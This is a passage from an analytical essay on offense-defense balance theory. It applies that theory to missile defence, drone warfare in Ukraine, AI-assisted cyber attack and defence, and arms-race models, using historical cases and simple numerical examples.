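Europe's leaders before 1914 believed they were in the top left-hand box. They expected a short war that the first side to move would win, so each side hurried to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood their own weapons, both sides would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. A false belief that attackers have the advantage can therefore be as dangerous as a real one. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, thinks such beliefs are the more urgent problem, because attackers have the advantage less often than people believe.

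The balance also affects how countries arm in peacetime. Suppose each country can restore its safety by spending half of what its rival has just added. If one adds $10 billion, the other adds $5 billion, the first responds with $2.5 billion, and together they never add more than $20 billion. If each has to spend twice what its rival added, the additions grow from $10 billion to $20 billion to $40 billion, and keep growing until the countries run out of money or sign a treaty.

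### Sorting the weapons

Diplomats tried to sort weapons at the disarmament conferences between the world wars, and mostly failed. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them, can support an attack. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops.

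AI makes sorting harder because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, as Zachary Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields*. He notes that armies have so far used autonomous weapons, such as mines and guns that shoot down incoming missiles, mainly for close-range defence. But a gun that protects a tank from missiles also protects it during an invasion.

Jervis still thought that some weapons are clearly offensive or defensive. Fortifications, fixed guns and warning systems are defensive because they cannot occupy anyone's land. Russia built its railways to a different width from its neighbours', which made them harder for an invader to use. Weapons that rely on surprise are nearly always for attack.

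He also used tanks to show that two countries can own the same weapon for different reasons. France needed tanks in 1940 only because Germany had them, while Germany would have needed tanks to break through the French lines even if France had none. The same test works for Taiwan. China would need landing ships to invade even if Taiwan had no navy, but Taiwan needs anti-ship missiles only because China has ships.

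A country that wants no new territory may still need offensive weapons. Defence may cost too much, the country may have to retake land it lost at the start of a war, or it may have promised to attack anyone who invades an ally. The last reason applies especially to the United States. Switzerland can defend itself with forces that stay at home, but American forces have to be able to cross an ocean to help an ally, so they can also threaten countries on the other side.

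### Can anyone measure the balance?

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann offered the most widely used measure of the offense-defense balance in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998). They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This ratio is *k* in the simple model of d/acc.

Van Evera's definition is broader and includes geography, military doctrine, social structure and alliances as well as technology. Critics complained that this makes his theory circular, because if the balance includes everything that makes conquest easy, it is true by definition that countries are conquered more often when the balance favours attack.

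Sean Lynn-Jones, who edited the journal *International Security*, reviewed the dispute in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001). Critics had said that nobody can classify weapons as offensive or defensive, that leaders misjudge the balance between offence and defence, that the balance always favours defence, and that other things matter more. Several scholars, including James Fearon and Stephen Biddle, had tested whether the balance predicts wars or the outcomes of battles, and concluded that it does not. At a conference at Harvard in 2000, Dan Reiter argued for abandoning the theory.

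Biddle's objection is the most serious for anyone who hopes to bring peace through better technology. According to a 2005 review of his book *Military Power*, he believes that how an army uses its forces matters as much as their number or technology. In March 1918, for example, the German army broke through British lines that had barely moved for years. It had few new weapons, but its infantry attacked in small groups that went around strongpoints, after a short bombardment instead of a long one. It also had extra divisions from the Russian front, so tactics were not the only cause. If Biddle is right, an interceptor or a drone has no fixed effect on the balance between attack and defence, and a government cannot give defence the advantage just by choosing which weapons to buy.

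Lynn-Jones found many of the criticisms unpersuasive, but he recommended that scholars stop looking for a single global offence-defence balance. The balance can vary by region and from one pair of countries to another.

It is easier to judge whether a weapon favours attack or defence in a particular war. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda adapt Glaser and Kaufmann's approach to drones in a war over Taiwan, looking at costs, territorial aims and how well each side uses its forces. They conclude that drones can help Taiwan by destroying more of an invading force and disrupting its supplies, but only if Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and changes how its forces fight.

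### Two balances for every pair of countries

Even a single pair of countries has two offense-defense balances, because either country could be the attacker. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from The Course Correct, uses three imaginary countries to explain why this matters. It is aimed at people who think faster progress on defensive technology will be enough to keep the world safe.

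To take half of mountainous Nationplace, the imaginary country of Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on defence, so defence has the advantage. To take all of it, Countryland might only have to match that spending, because Nationplace's small population could not defend the whole country. Making one kind of attack more expensive may therefore tempt an enemy to try a more ambitious one.

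Countryland is flat and exposed, and Nationplace has built its army for attack. If Nationplace invaded, it would have to spend only a sixth of what Countryland spent on defence.

Both countries do better attacking than defending. Countryland's disadvantage is smaller when it attacks, and Nationplace's advantage is twice as large when it attacks (6 instead of 3). Multiplying the two ratios leads to the same conclusion, because 3 × 1/6 is 1/2, and a result below 1 means that the pair as a whole favours attack.

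Countryland now builds a wall that raises the ratio for an invasion by Nationplace from 1:6 to 1:1. The combined ratio becomes 3:1, and both countries do better to defend. Nationplace's mountains already made it so hard to invade that any ratio better than 1:3 for Countryland would have been enough, even if Countryland remained less safe than Nationplace.

The combined ratio compares attacking with defending, and measures how dangerous a quarrel between two countries would be. It cannot predict whether they will quarrel, because it leaves out whether either wants anything from the other. Two friendly neighbours can have a ratio far below 1 and never fight.

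### How a wall can help an attacker

In the essay, a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled biological weapons. It has never used them against Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's wall also runs along its border with Stateground, and makes an attack safer for Stateground by keeping the disease inside Countryland.

The essay supposes that the combined ratio between these two countries is now 1:50. For the whole system, it takes the geometric mean of the two pairs' ratios, the square root of 3 × 0.02, which is about 1:4. Although the wall made Countryland safer from Nationplace, the system still favours attack.

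The essay calls the choice of average an open question. An ordinary average of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which suggests that defence has the advantage. But if the ratios are inverted to show the cost of defence divided by the cost of attack, the average is about 25, which suggests that attack has a huge advantage. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. However, it still counts every pair equally, even though a plague matters more than a border war, so a government would do better to look for the worst pair than to average them all.

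Fortifications cannot be used to invade a country, but they have helped attackers. Jervis quotes a remark that Churchill attributed to the German foreign minister in 1936. Once Germany had fortified its western border, the minister said, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany and would change their foreign policies. The forts made it harder for France to rescue Czechoslovakia or Poland.

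Buterin could answer that Countryland's mistake was building one defence and neglecting the others, since the biological defences in his programme would have made Stateground's weapons less useful. The essay accepts that Countryland might do better to spend on such defences, even if that left it more exposed to Nationplace. It also suggests an alliance with Stateground, because diplomacy can remove a reason to attack that a wall would leave in place.

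### When both sides spend more

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio can also change as both sides build up their forces, even if nobody invents anything. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that a build-up can help attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program contains ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each finds one flaw per unit of effort. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each spends five units of effort, the attacker finds five flaws, but on average the defender has already fixed half of them.

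| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search software for flaws only a little, they are unlikely to find the same ones, so more searching by both mostly helps the attacker. With enough searching, the defender finds almost all the flaws. If AI makes searching easier for both, software could become less secure before it becomes more secure.

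The same thing can happen on a battlefield. Suppose an attacker could strike at any of ten points along a border, needs twice the defender's strength to break through, and can fit at most one division at each point. If each side has one division, the defender has to spread its forces thinly, so 0.8 of a division gets through. With two divisions each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender has half a division at every point and nothing gets through.

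A defence that covers a whole border can be much more than twice as valuable as one that covers half. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France's Maginot Line had this problem of incomplete coverage in 1940. The fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans went around them.

These results apply when both sides increase their efforts together. In the software example, extra effort by the defender alone always helps the defender, while extra effort by the attacker alone never does. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, worry that only the attackers will increase their efforts. Many organisations use old software and spend little on security, and a British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. AI could make it worthwhile to attack firms that were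 previously not worth a criminal's time, and those firms will not reach the safe end of the table if they never start searching.

Missile defence may never reach the safe end. Suppose an attacker fires 100 missiles at a warship, which launches two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles, or 25, get through. If both sides double their numbers, 50 get through. The ship could avoid this only by launching so many interceptors that nothing could pass between them, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They are far from certain, but think defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn.

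### When a shield is a threat

Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Jervis concluded that when two countries deter each other by threatening to retaliate, weapons that threaten cities are defensive, while systems that protect cities are offensive because a country that has them no longer fears retaliation.

A weak missile shield is more threatening than it looks, because it is most useful to a country that attacks first. Suppose a country has 400 nuclear missiles and its rival has a shield that can stop 30. If the country fires all of them, 370 get through, so the shield is almost useless against a full attack. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 95% of the missiles, only 20 are left, and the shield can stop them all.

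What the interceptors protect therefore matters. In the Cold War, some supporters of arms control opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile silos. Protecting silos preserves a country's ability to retaliate without weakening any other country's. Missile submarines likewise pose little threat to each other, but the sensors and weapons used to hunt them do threaten them. So AI that finds submarines would count as offensive in Jervis's terms, even if it controlled no weapons.

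In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002. In 2018 President Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, both designed to evade such defences, and presented his new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a much larger shield in January 2025, which he later named Golden Dome. Earlier governments had designed the national missile defence to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea, and relied on nuclear retaliation to deter Russia and China. Trump wants Golden Dome to stop attacks from Russia and China as well. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which would try to hit missiles shortly after launch, while their engines are still burning. A long-range missile's engines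 burn for only about three to five minutes, so computers would have to do most of the tracking and aiming, and people would have very little time to approve a shot.

In May 2025 Trump said the shield would cost about $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. Congress provided roughly $25 billion that July. But the Congressional Budget Office had estimated in May that the orbiting interceptors alone would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, even if they only had to stop one or two missiles. The cost is high because the interceptors keep moving in orbit, so a country needs a great many to have a few in the right place at any moment. Stopping a large Russian attack would take far more interceptors.

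In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising and objected that it ignored the connection between offensive and defensive nuclear arms, which is essentially Jervis's argument. China's foreign ministry later urged the United States to abandon the shield. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States, but said it would make talks on nuclear arms necessary.

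Russia and China both build missile defences of their own, so their complaints are partly self-serving. Their fear is still reasonable. China's is especially so, because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than Russia's and a missile defence of a given size could stop a larger share of it. American leaders may not intend to strike first, but Chinese planners have to consider what a future president might do, as Buterin does.

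Supporters of Golden Dome can reply that deterrence sometimes fails, and that a president should not leave millions of people unprotected to reassure a rival. A shield could also stop an accidental launch, or an attack by a leader who did not care about retaliation. These are good reasons for a small shield, but weaker ones for a shield large enough to worry Russia and China. Both countries can respond with more missiles, decoys or weapons that fly underneath it, and the United States would then have spent a great deal to face a larger threat.

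### What still counts as defence

Buterin's label "defensive" fits Israel's Iron Dome better than Golden Dome. Iron Dome shoots down mainly short-range rockets, and the groups that fire them do not depend on nuclear retaliation to survive. Iron Dome may make Israel more willing to fight, because its own people suffer less, but it does not give a nuclear power reason to fear being disarmed.

The distinction can still be useful despite hard cases like Golden Dome. When diplomats between the world wars complained that nobody could draw an exact line, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered that many cases still fell clearly on one side or the other. The delegates did agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful for attack.

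A power grid that keeps working after an attack is about as clearly defensive as anything a government can buy. The United States could not use one to invade another country, it does not rely on surprise, and China would lose nothing if the United States had one.

Jervis's theory suggests a possible objection even here. He classed "passive" city defences, such as shelters, as offensive between nuclear powers, because they also reduce the harm from retaliation. If resilient supplies of food and power prevented most of the deaths that Buterin expects from broken supply chains, a ruthless government might fear nuclear war less.

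In practice, this effect is probably tiny. A country with a perfect grid would still lose its largest cities in a nuclear war, and hardly any leader would start one because the power would stay on elsewhere. A stronger grid also helps against storms, accidents and cyberattacks, which are much more likely than a nuclear war.

The United States can use interceptors to protect its air bases, missile silos and allies' cities from drones and conventional missiles without much effect on Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. Trying to protect the whole country from their nuclear missiles would threaten that ability.

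## Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

A government that wants to strengthen defence needs to know which side AI is already helping. So far, that depends on whether the attacker wants to take land, destroy something from a distance or break into a computer.

### RAND's four competitions

In January 2026 RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). The seven researchers divided war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They considered how each would change if AI meant that human brainpower was no longer scarce. They relied on simple models, history and the theory of computing, and they call the result a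 preliminary assessment.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* predicts that AI will make large numbers of cheap weapons more valuable and will still allow forces to hide despite better sensors. It also suggests that headquarters and front-line units will go on sharing decisions much as they do now, and that AI could help cyber defenders more than attackers. Only the cyber prediction directly compares attack and defence. Cheap weapons and good hiding places can help either side, depending on who has to move and how far.

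### When many cheap drones beat a few good ones

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality combine in a battle where everyone on one side can shoot at everyone on the other. The RAND researchers applied his "square law" to an imaginary battle between 300 excellent fighter jets and 950 cheap drones, in which each fighter destroys enemies nine times as fast as each drone.

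Let *F* be the number of fighters left and *D* the number of drones left. At any moment the drones' losses are proportional to 9*F* and the fighters' losses are proportional to *D*. This means 9*F*² − *D*² stays the same, so the drones win if *D*² is larger than 9*F*² at the start. With 950 drones and 300 fighters, *D*² starts at 902,500 and 9*F*² at 810,000. The drones destroy every fighter, and about 300 drones survive.

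The drone side loses about 650 aircraft and the fighter side loses 300, but the drone side started with so many more that it loses a smaller percentage of its force.

They may also be cheaper in total. According to ScienceBlog, one crewed J-20 fighter costs China an estimated 4.7 times as much as a drone like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 fighters, so the winning side would spend about a third less than the loser. With equal budgets, such drones could beat fighters up to 22 times as good, because 4.7² is 22.

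The researchers doubt that anyone will get an advantage that large against an advanced rival. They put the limit at roughly nine to one, based on the advantage that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had over the American P-51 in 1945. One aircraft is weak evidence for a general limit. American pilots also shot down many Me 262s during take-off and landing, when the jets were slow, which is not the kind of open battle that the square law describes.

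The law also holds only if the whole force arrives together. If the 950 drones come in two waves of 475, the fighters destroy both waves and have about 200 aircraft left. If the fighting consists of separate duels, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers, not to their square, and the fighters win easily, with a strength of 2,700 (9 × 300) against 950.

Cheap drones favour whoever can bring a lot of them to the same place at the same time. A defender often finds this easier, because its drones don't need much range and its factories and depots are nearby. But an attacker can choose where to strike and gather its forces there first.

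### Hiding, finding and giving orders

The RAND researchers doubt the common expectation that AI will make the battlefield transparent by combining data from satellites, radar and drones. One reason is that combining such data is an NP-hard problem, which roughly means that no known method is always fast when the problem is large. A defender can make the problem larger by adding decoys. The researchers imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct the decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. An earlier article in War on the Rocks suggested that an army could add signs of fakery to its genuine signals, so that the enemy's AI could never learn what a real one looks like.

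NP-hardness offers less protection than it seems to, because it concerns the hardest cases and programs often find good enough answers to ordinary ones. The argument works better for a nuclear deterrent than for an armoured division, because an attacker has to find every nuclear missile but doesn't need to find every tank.

Hiding generally helps defenders more, since a soldier in a covered trench can stay still while an attacker has to move.

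The RAND researchers also doubt that one brilliant AI general will direct everything. Front-line units have information that even a cleverer headquarters would lack, and jamming makes the problem worse. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises American forces to assume they will have poor or no communications in most future operations. A defender can prepare by laying cables and rehearsing on its own ground, which an army advancing into foreign territory cannot do.

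### Taking land in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test so far of what cheap drones do to an invading army. Russia captured about 1,700 square kilometres in 2026 by the Ukrainian army chief's count, and 6,500 by its own (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026, not the 6,500*). Even the Russian figure is about 1% of Ukraine.

Russia lost ground in October. Its forces took about 140 square kilometres and lost 167, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front (Critical Threats, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*, 2026). In November they took or consolidated nearly 197 square kilometres, for a net gain of just under 20. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports Ukraine's estimate that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month.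 That is roughly 350 soldiers for every square kilometre Russia took or consolidated, before subtracting the ground it lost.

*Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (Saillofest, 2026) found that Russian losses doubled in a year while territorial gains fell to almost nothing. Since January 2025, Russia has tended to gain less land in months with heavier losses. The trend is hard to dismiss, even though the casualty figures come from one side in the war.

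Drones cause most of these casualties, and they are good at stopping tanks because they are cheap enough to use in large numbers. Suppose a $500 drone has a one-in-ten chance of disabling a tank. Twenty of them would cost $10,000 and together have an 88% chance of disabling a tank worth several million dollars. The attacker needs many vehicles to survive the journey, and then has to supply its soldiers along roads that drones are watching.

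The same drones protect the land that Russia has already taken. Ukraine gained a net 27 square kilometres in October, and Russia holds roughly 115,000. At that pace Ukraine would need more than three centuries to recover it all.

Drones are only part of the explanation, because mines, trenches, artillery and a shortage of soldiers also slow both armies down. Much of the evidence is also about cheap drones rather than AI. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, reported after visiting Ukraine that people were flying most of the drones remotely, so jamming the radio link made them useless. AI that can finish an attack without the link would make drones harder to stop, whichever side used them.

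### Striking from a distance

The qualities that make drones good at stopping tanks also make them good at burning refineries. A refinery can't move or hide, and the attacker doesn't need to send soldiers to occupy it. The defender has to guard every refinery, power station and city, while the attacker can choose one and send all its drones there.

*Ukraine Update* (Hill, 2026) reports that Ukraine hit 58 targets inside Russia in November, 29 of them belonging to the oil and gas industry. Petrol ran short in parts of Russia, but the country still had enough diesel, which matters more to its army. The strikes have therefore been expensive for Russia but have not stopped the war.

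Russia does the same to Ukraine on a larger scale. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia added jet-powered drones to its slower propeller-driven ones during 2026, while Ukraine developed drones that hunt other drones. In early December, Russia was stepping up its attacks on Kyiv and other cities, with three daytime strikes in a row, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026).

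How often Ukraine stops these attacks depends heavily on the weapon. The drone figures below cover one week in late November and come from the Ukrainian General Staff, as reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The missile figure comes from *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (NV, 2026).

| Russian weapon | Period | Share stopped |
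|---|---|---|
| Drones without jet engines | One week in November 2026 | 91% |
| Jet-powered Shahed drones | One week in November 2026 | 77% |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | September to late November 2026 | 8% |

Even with these high rates against drones, Ukraine failed to stop 255 jet drones and about 70 others that week. Zoria (2026) explains in *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* that mobile gun teams and interceptor drones now catch most slow drones, and that ballistic missiles are the main gap in Ukraine's defences.

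Defence against jet drones has improved quickly. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down only 55% of them in September. The share getting through has since fallen from 45% to 23%, if that one week was typical. Russia would now have to launch about twice as many to do the same damage, and it may try to. President Zelenskyy said captured documents show Russia planning to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target.

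### What it costs to stop a drone

Shooting down one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the interceptor, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026). Interceptor drones are the cheapest option. Even a propeller-driven Shahed probably costs Russia tens of thousands of dollars, so a defender using $2,000 interceptors could miss several times and still spend less than the attacker.

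Ballistic missiles reverse this. They fall at several times the speed of sound, too fast for an interceptor drone to catch, so Ukraine also needs PAC-3 interceptors, the missiles that its Patriot system fires. The United States has approved the sale of 500 PAC-3s to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each. The $2.1 billion would buy about a million interceptor drones. *Why Ukraine’s new Patriot deal won’t solve its biggest air defense problem* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the PAC-3s will arrive only after 2030.

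Comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of its target leaves out the damage the interceptor prevents. Firing a $4 million missile at a cheap drone makes sense if the drone is about to destroy a $100 million power station. It makes less sense if doing so leaves no interceptors for a ballistic missile that arrives an hour later.

In March 2024 the Marginal Revolution blog post *Do current trends in drone technology favor offense or defense* argued that drones favour countries that can replace their losses quickly or don't care about them, because they put moderately valuable things such as tanks and refineries at risk on both sides. The post tentatively suggests that this could help the worse governments in the long run. Russia's willingness to lose soldiers has gained it very little land in 2026, which is some comfort.

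### AI in cyber attack and defence

Both attackers and defenders can use AI to find flaws in software. Google used it to discover a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed the bug before releasing the code, according to Murphy and Stone. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them.

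Until now a shortage of experts has limited what attackers could do. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this shortage is the main reason publicly known cyber operations have rarely changed the course of a conflict, and that AI will ease the shortage. Murphy and Stone make a similar argument about crime, saying that there have always been more vulnerable companies than skilled people to attack them.

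The RAND researchers are more hopeful about defence. They think AI could help programmers write code with far fewer flaws, which would leave attackers less to find. But the defender's own AI becomes a target. A hacker who takes over the program that monitors a network may gain access to the whole network.

Better code will take years to replace what people use now, so for now a lot depends on how fast organisations install fixes. When a company releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Suppose this takes them ten days and an organisation installs the fix after 14, leaving it exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the organisation is exposed for 13 days. A careful organisation that installs fixes after two days would have been safe before, but is now exposed for one day. Murphy and Stone therefore warn that it won't be enough for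 weak organisations to catch up with today's best.

Defenders can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, but fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. A hospital, for example, can't install an untested fix on a machine that keeps patients alive. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, treats this as a lasting disadvantage, because attackers adapt immediately while defenders have to change their systems safely.

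His model gives the chance of a successful break-in as

*q*₀*h* / (*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *E*)),

where *q*₀ is the chance when neither side uses AI, *h* is how many times stronger AI makes the attack, and *E* is the strength that AI adds to the defence. The attacker's AI raises *h* and also lowers *E*, because the attacker learns to get around whatever the defender has installed. The table uses invented numbers, with *q*₀ at 20%.

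| Who uses AI | *h* | *E* | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Only the defender | 1 | 3 | 6% |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 17% |
| Both, with the defence spread over ten unconnected systems | 2 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Only the attacker | 2 | 0 | 33% |

With these numbers, the attacker's response removes most of what the defender gained, but a defender who does nothing is twice as likely to suffer a break-in. The defence becomes almost useless when it is spread over many systems that don't share warnings. Bono shows that the number of systems no longer matters if a threat detected on one fully informs the defence of all the others.

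Sharing warnings between organisations would help in the same way, but each has too little reason to pay for it, since much of the benefit goes to others. Bono suspects that companies instead spend too much on their own protection, which partly just sends attackers to someone else. Warnings help only after the break-in if hackers corrupt a supplier's software, as Russian intelligence did with the company SolarWinds in 2020, because every customer who installs the software lets them in.

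Poorly defended organisations lose the most. In the British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Companies tend to increase security spending only after an attack. A small water utility may therefore be in greater danger from AI than the Pentagon.

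### Has the balance ever changed much?

History gives some reason to doubt that AI will change the balance between attack and defence much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overwhelmed the internet. Reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper, without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per head rose and fell between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, even as armies went from swords to nuclear weapons.

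One possible explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. Invaders have to hold the territory they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also makes it harder for attackers to defend themselves.

Deaths are a poor measure of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because strong defences save lives only if they deter an attack. The First World War killed about nine million soldiers even though defenders had the advantage for most of it, and Russia's losses in 2026 reached record levels while its army barely advanced.

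The balance between attack and defence has also shifted before. For about a thousand years no army broke through Constantinople's land walls by force, until Ottoman cannon breached them in 1453. Within about a century, Italian engineers had developed low, thick, angled walls that cannon struggled to break. Such shifts may cancel out over several centuries, but the new walls came too late to protect the people of Constantinople.

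The balance between countries could also stay stable while small groups become more capable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. A cartel does not have to defend territory the way a country does, so the explanation for past stability applies less well to cartels.

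History is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will make every attack or every defence succeed. It is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because AI may change weapons faster than armies and companies can respond.

### Large and small countries

The evidence supports different answers for different kinds of attack.

| The attacker's aim | Side with the advantage | Strength of the evidence |
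|---|---|---|
| Take and hold land | Defender | Good for Ukraine, less certain elsewhere |
| Destroy distant targets with drones | Attacker, but cheap interceptors are narrowing the gap | Good, though it rests on one war |
| Destroy distant targets with ballistic missiles | Attacker, unless the defender has many costly interceptors | Good for Ukraine |
| Break into poorly defended computers | Attacker | Moderate |
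| Break into well-defended computers | Unclear, possibly the defender in the long run | Mostly theoretical |

The United States gains little from the defender's advantage on land, because two oceans already make it almost impossible to invade. It is more exposed to the attacks that AI makes easier, because oceans don't stop hackers and may not stop drones. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Someone could attack American bases the same way, from trucks or a cargo ship. For its own safety, the United States has more to gain from secure software, a sturdier power grid and defences around its bases than from a lead in attack drones.

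Fighting overseas would also become harder. American forces crossing the Pacific might arrive in stages, like the two waves of drones in the Lanchester example, and meet an enemy that had all its cheap weapons close by. This is a problem for supporters of dominance, and for Taiwan and other allies that expect American help.

A small country with a hostile neighbour gains more on land. It can stockpile drones, mines and decoys to make an invasion extremely expensive, even if its army is much smaller. It can also threaten the neighbour's refineries, as Ukraine has done without a large air force. But it can't prevent a long bombardment, and a larger neighbour can usually build more drones. It needs shelters, spare parts for its power grid and its own interceptor factories before a war starts, because anything ordered afterwards may take as long to arrive as Ukraine's Patriots.

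## Would American building feed an arms race?

Rivals will notice whatever the United States buys, for attack or defence, and may buy more in response. How strongly they respond depends partly on why they arm, for which political scientists have two competing explanations.

### Fear or ambition?

Robert Jervis compared the spiral model with other accounts in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, a country that only wants to be safe sees a rival arming, becomes afraid and arms too. The rival, which also only wanted to be safe, treats this as proof of hostility. Each government knows its own weapons are for defence and tends to assume the other side knows it too, so it cannot think of an innocent reason for the other's build-up.

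In the deterrence model, the rival is waiting for a chance to take something it wants. Weakness encourages it to attack, and concessions encourage it to demand more. People who favour this model usually cite the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Those who favour the spiral model usually cite the outbreak of the First World War in 1914.

The two models recommend opposite policies, so a government that picks the wrong one can do a lot of damage.

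| | The United States builds | The United States holds back |
|---|---|---|
| China mainly wants to be safe | An expensive race that neither side wanted | Both are safe and save money |
| China would take Taiwan by force if it could | China decides against it | China may attack |

Between 2010 and 2015, American military spending fell by about a fifth after inflation. If China were arming out of fear of the United States, its build-up should have slowed a little. Instead, its official defence budget grew by more than 10% a year, and from late 2013 it built artificial islands in disputed parts of the South China Sea. This supports the deterrence model, though less than it seems to, because the Obama administration was moving forces towards Asia at the time and Chinese planners may have paid more attention to that than to the budget.

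The risk of an arms race also depends on whether China speeds up when the United States does. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026), Chinese military spending has grown by a steady 7–8% a year since 2016. American spending was much less regular over the same period, so China's spending probably depends more on its own economy than on what the United States spends. However, many analysts think fear of American missile defences and precision weapons is one reason China has expanded its nuclear arsenal, which by outside estimates roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads.

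China has also bought equipment it would hardly need to protect itself from the United States. In early 2025, photographs showed new Chinese barges with long folding bridges that could unload vehicles onto a beach.

China therefore seems to fit both models. It has reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent, so an American system that threatened its nuclear missiles could start a spiral. It also wants Taiwan, and obvious American weakness near the island could encourage it to invade. (China's government says its forces only protect Chinese territory, but it counts Taiwan as part of that territory.) A government should therefore consider which model fits each weapon rather than choose one for the whole relationship.

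### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described the arms race spiral in equations. In his model, a country wants some weapons whatever its rival does, and more for every weapon the rival has. The cost of maintaining its existing arms limits how much it arms.

Let the fixed amount be 10, let *k* be the fraction of the rival's arms that a country tries to match, and let each unit of arms create one unit of pressure to cut. If a country has *x* and its rival has *y*, then

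change in *x* = 10 + *ky* − *x*.

Arms stop changing when *x* = 10 + *ky*. If the two countries are alike, each settles at 10/(1 − *k*). When *k* is 0.5, each settles at 20, where the pressure to arm (10 plus half of 20) equals the cost of upkeep. When *k* reaches 1, the pressure to arm always exceeds the cost of upkeep by 10, so arms grow without limit.

Now suppose the United States decides, for reasons of its own, that its fixed amount should be 20 instead of 10.

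| *k* for both countries | Arms each, if both start from 10 | American arms after the increase | Rival's arms after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 33 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 153 | 147 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

When *k* is 0.9 rather than 0.5, the United States needs more than four times as many weapons to get a slightly smaller lead. A build-up can therefore put a country ahead but gain it very little for the number of weapons it builds.

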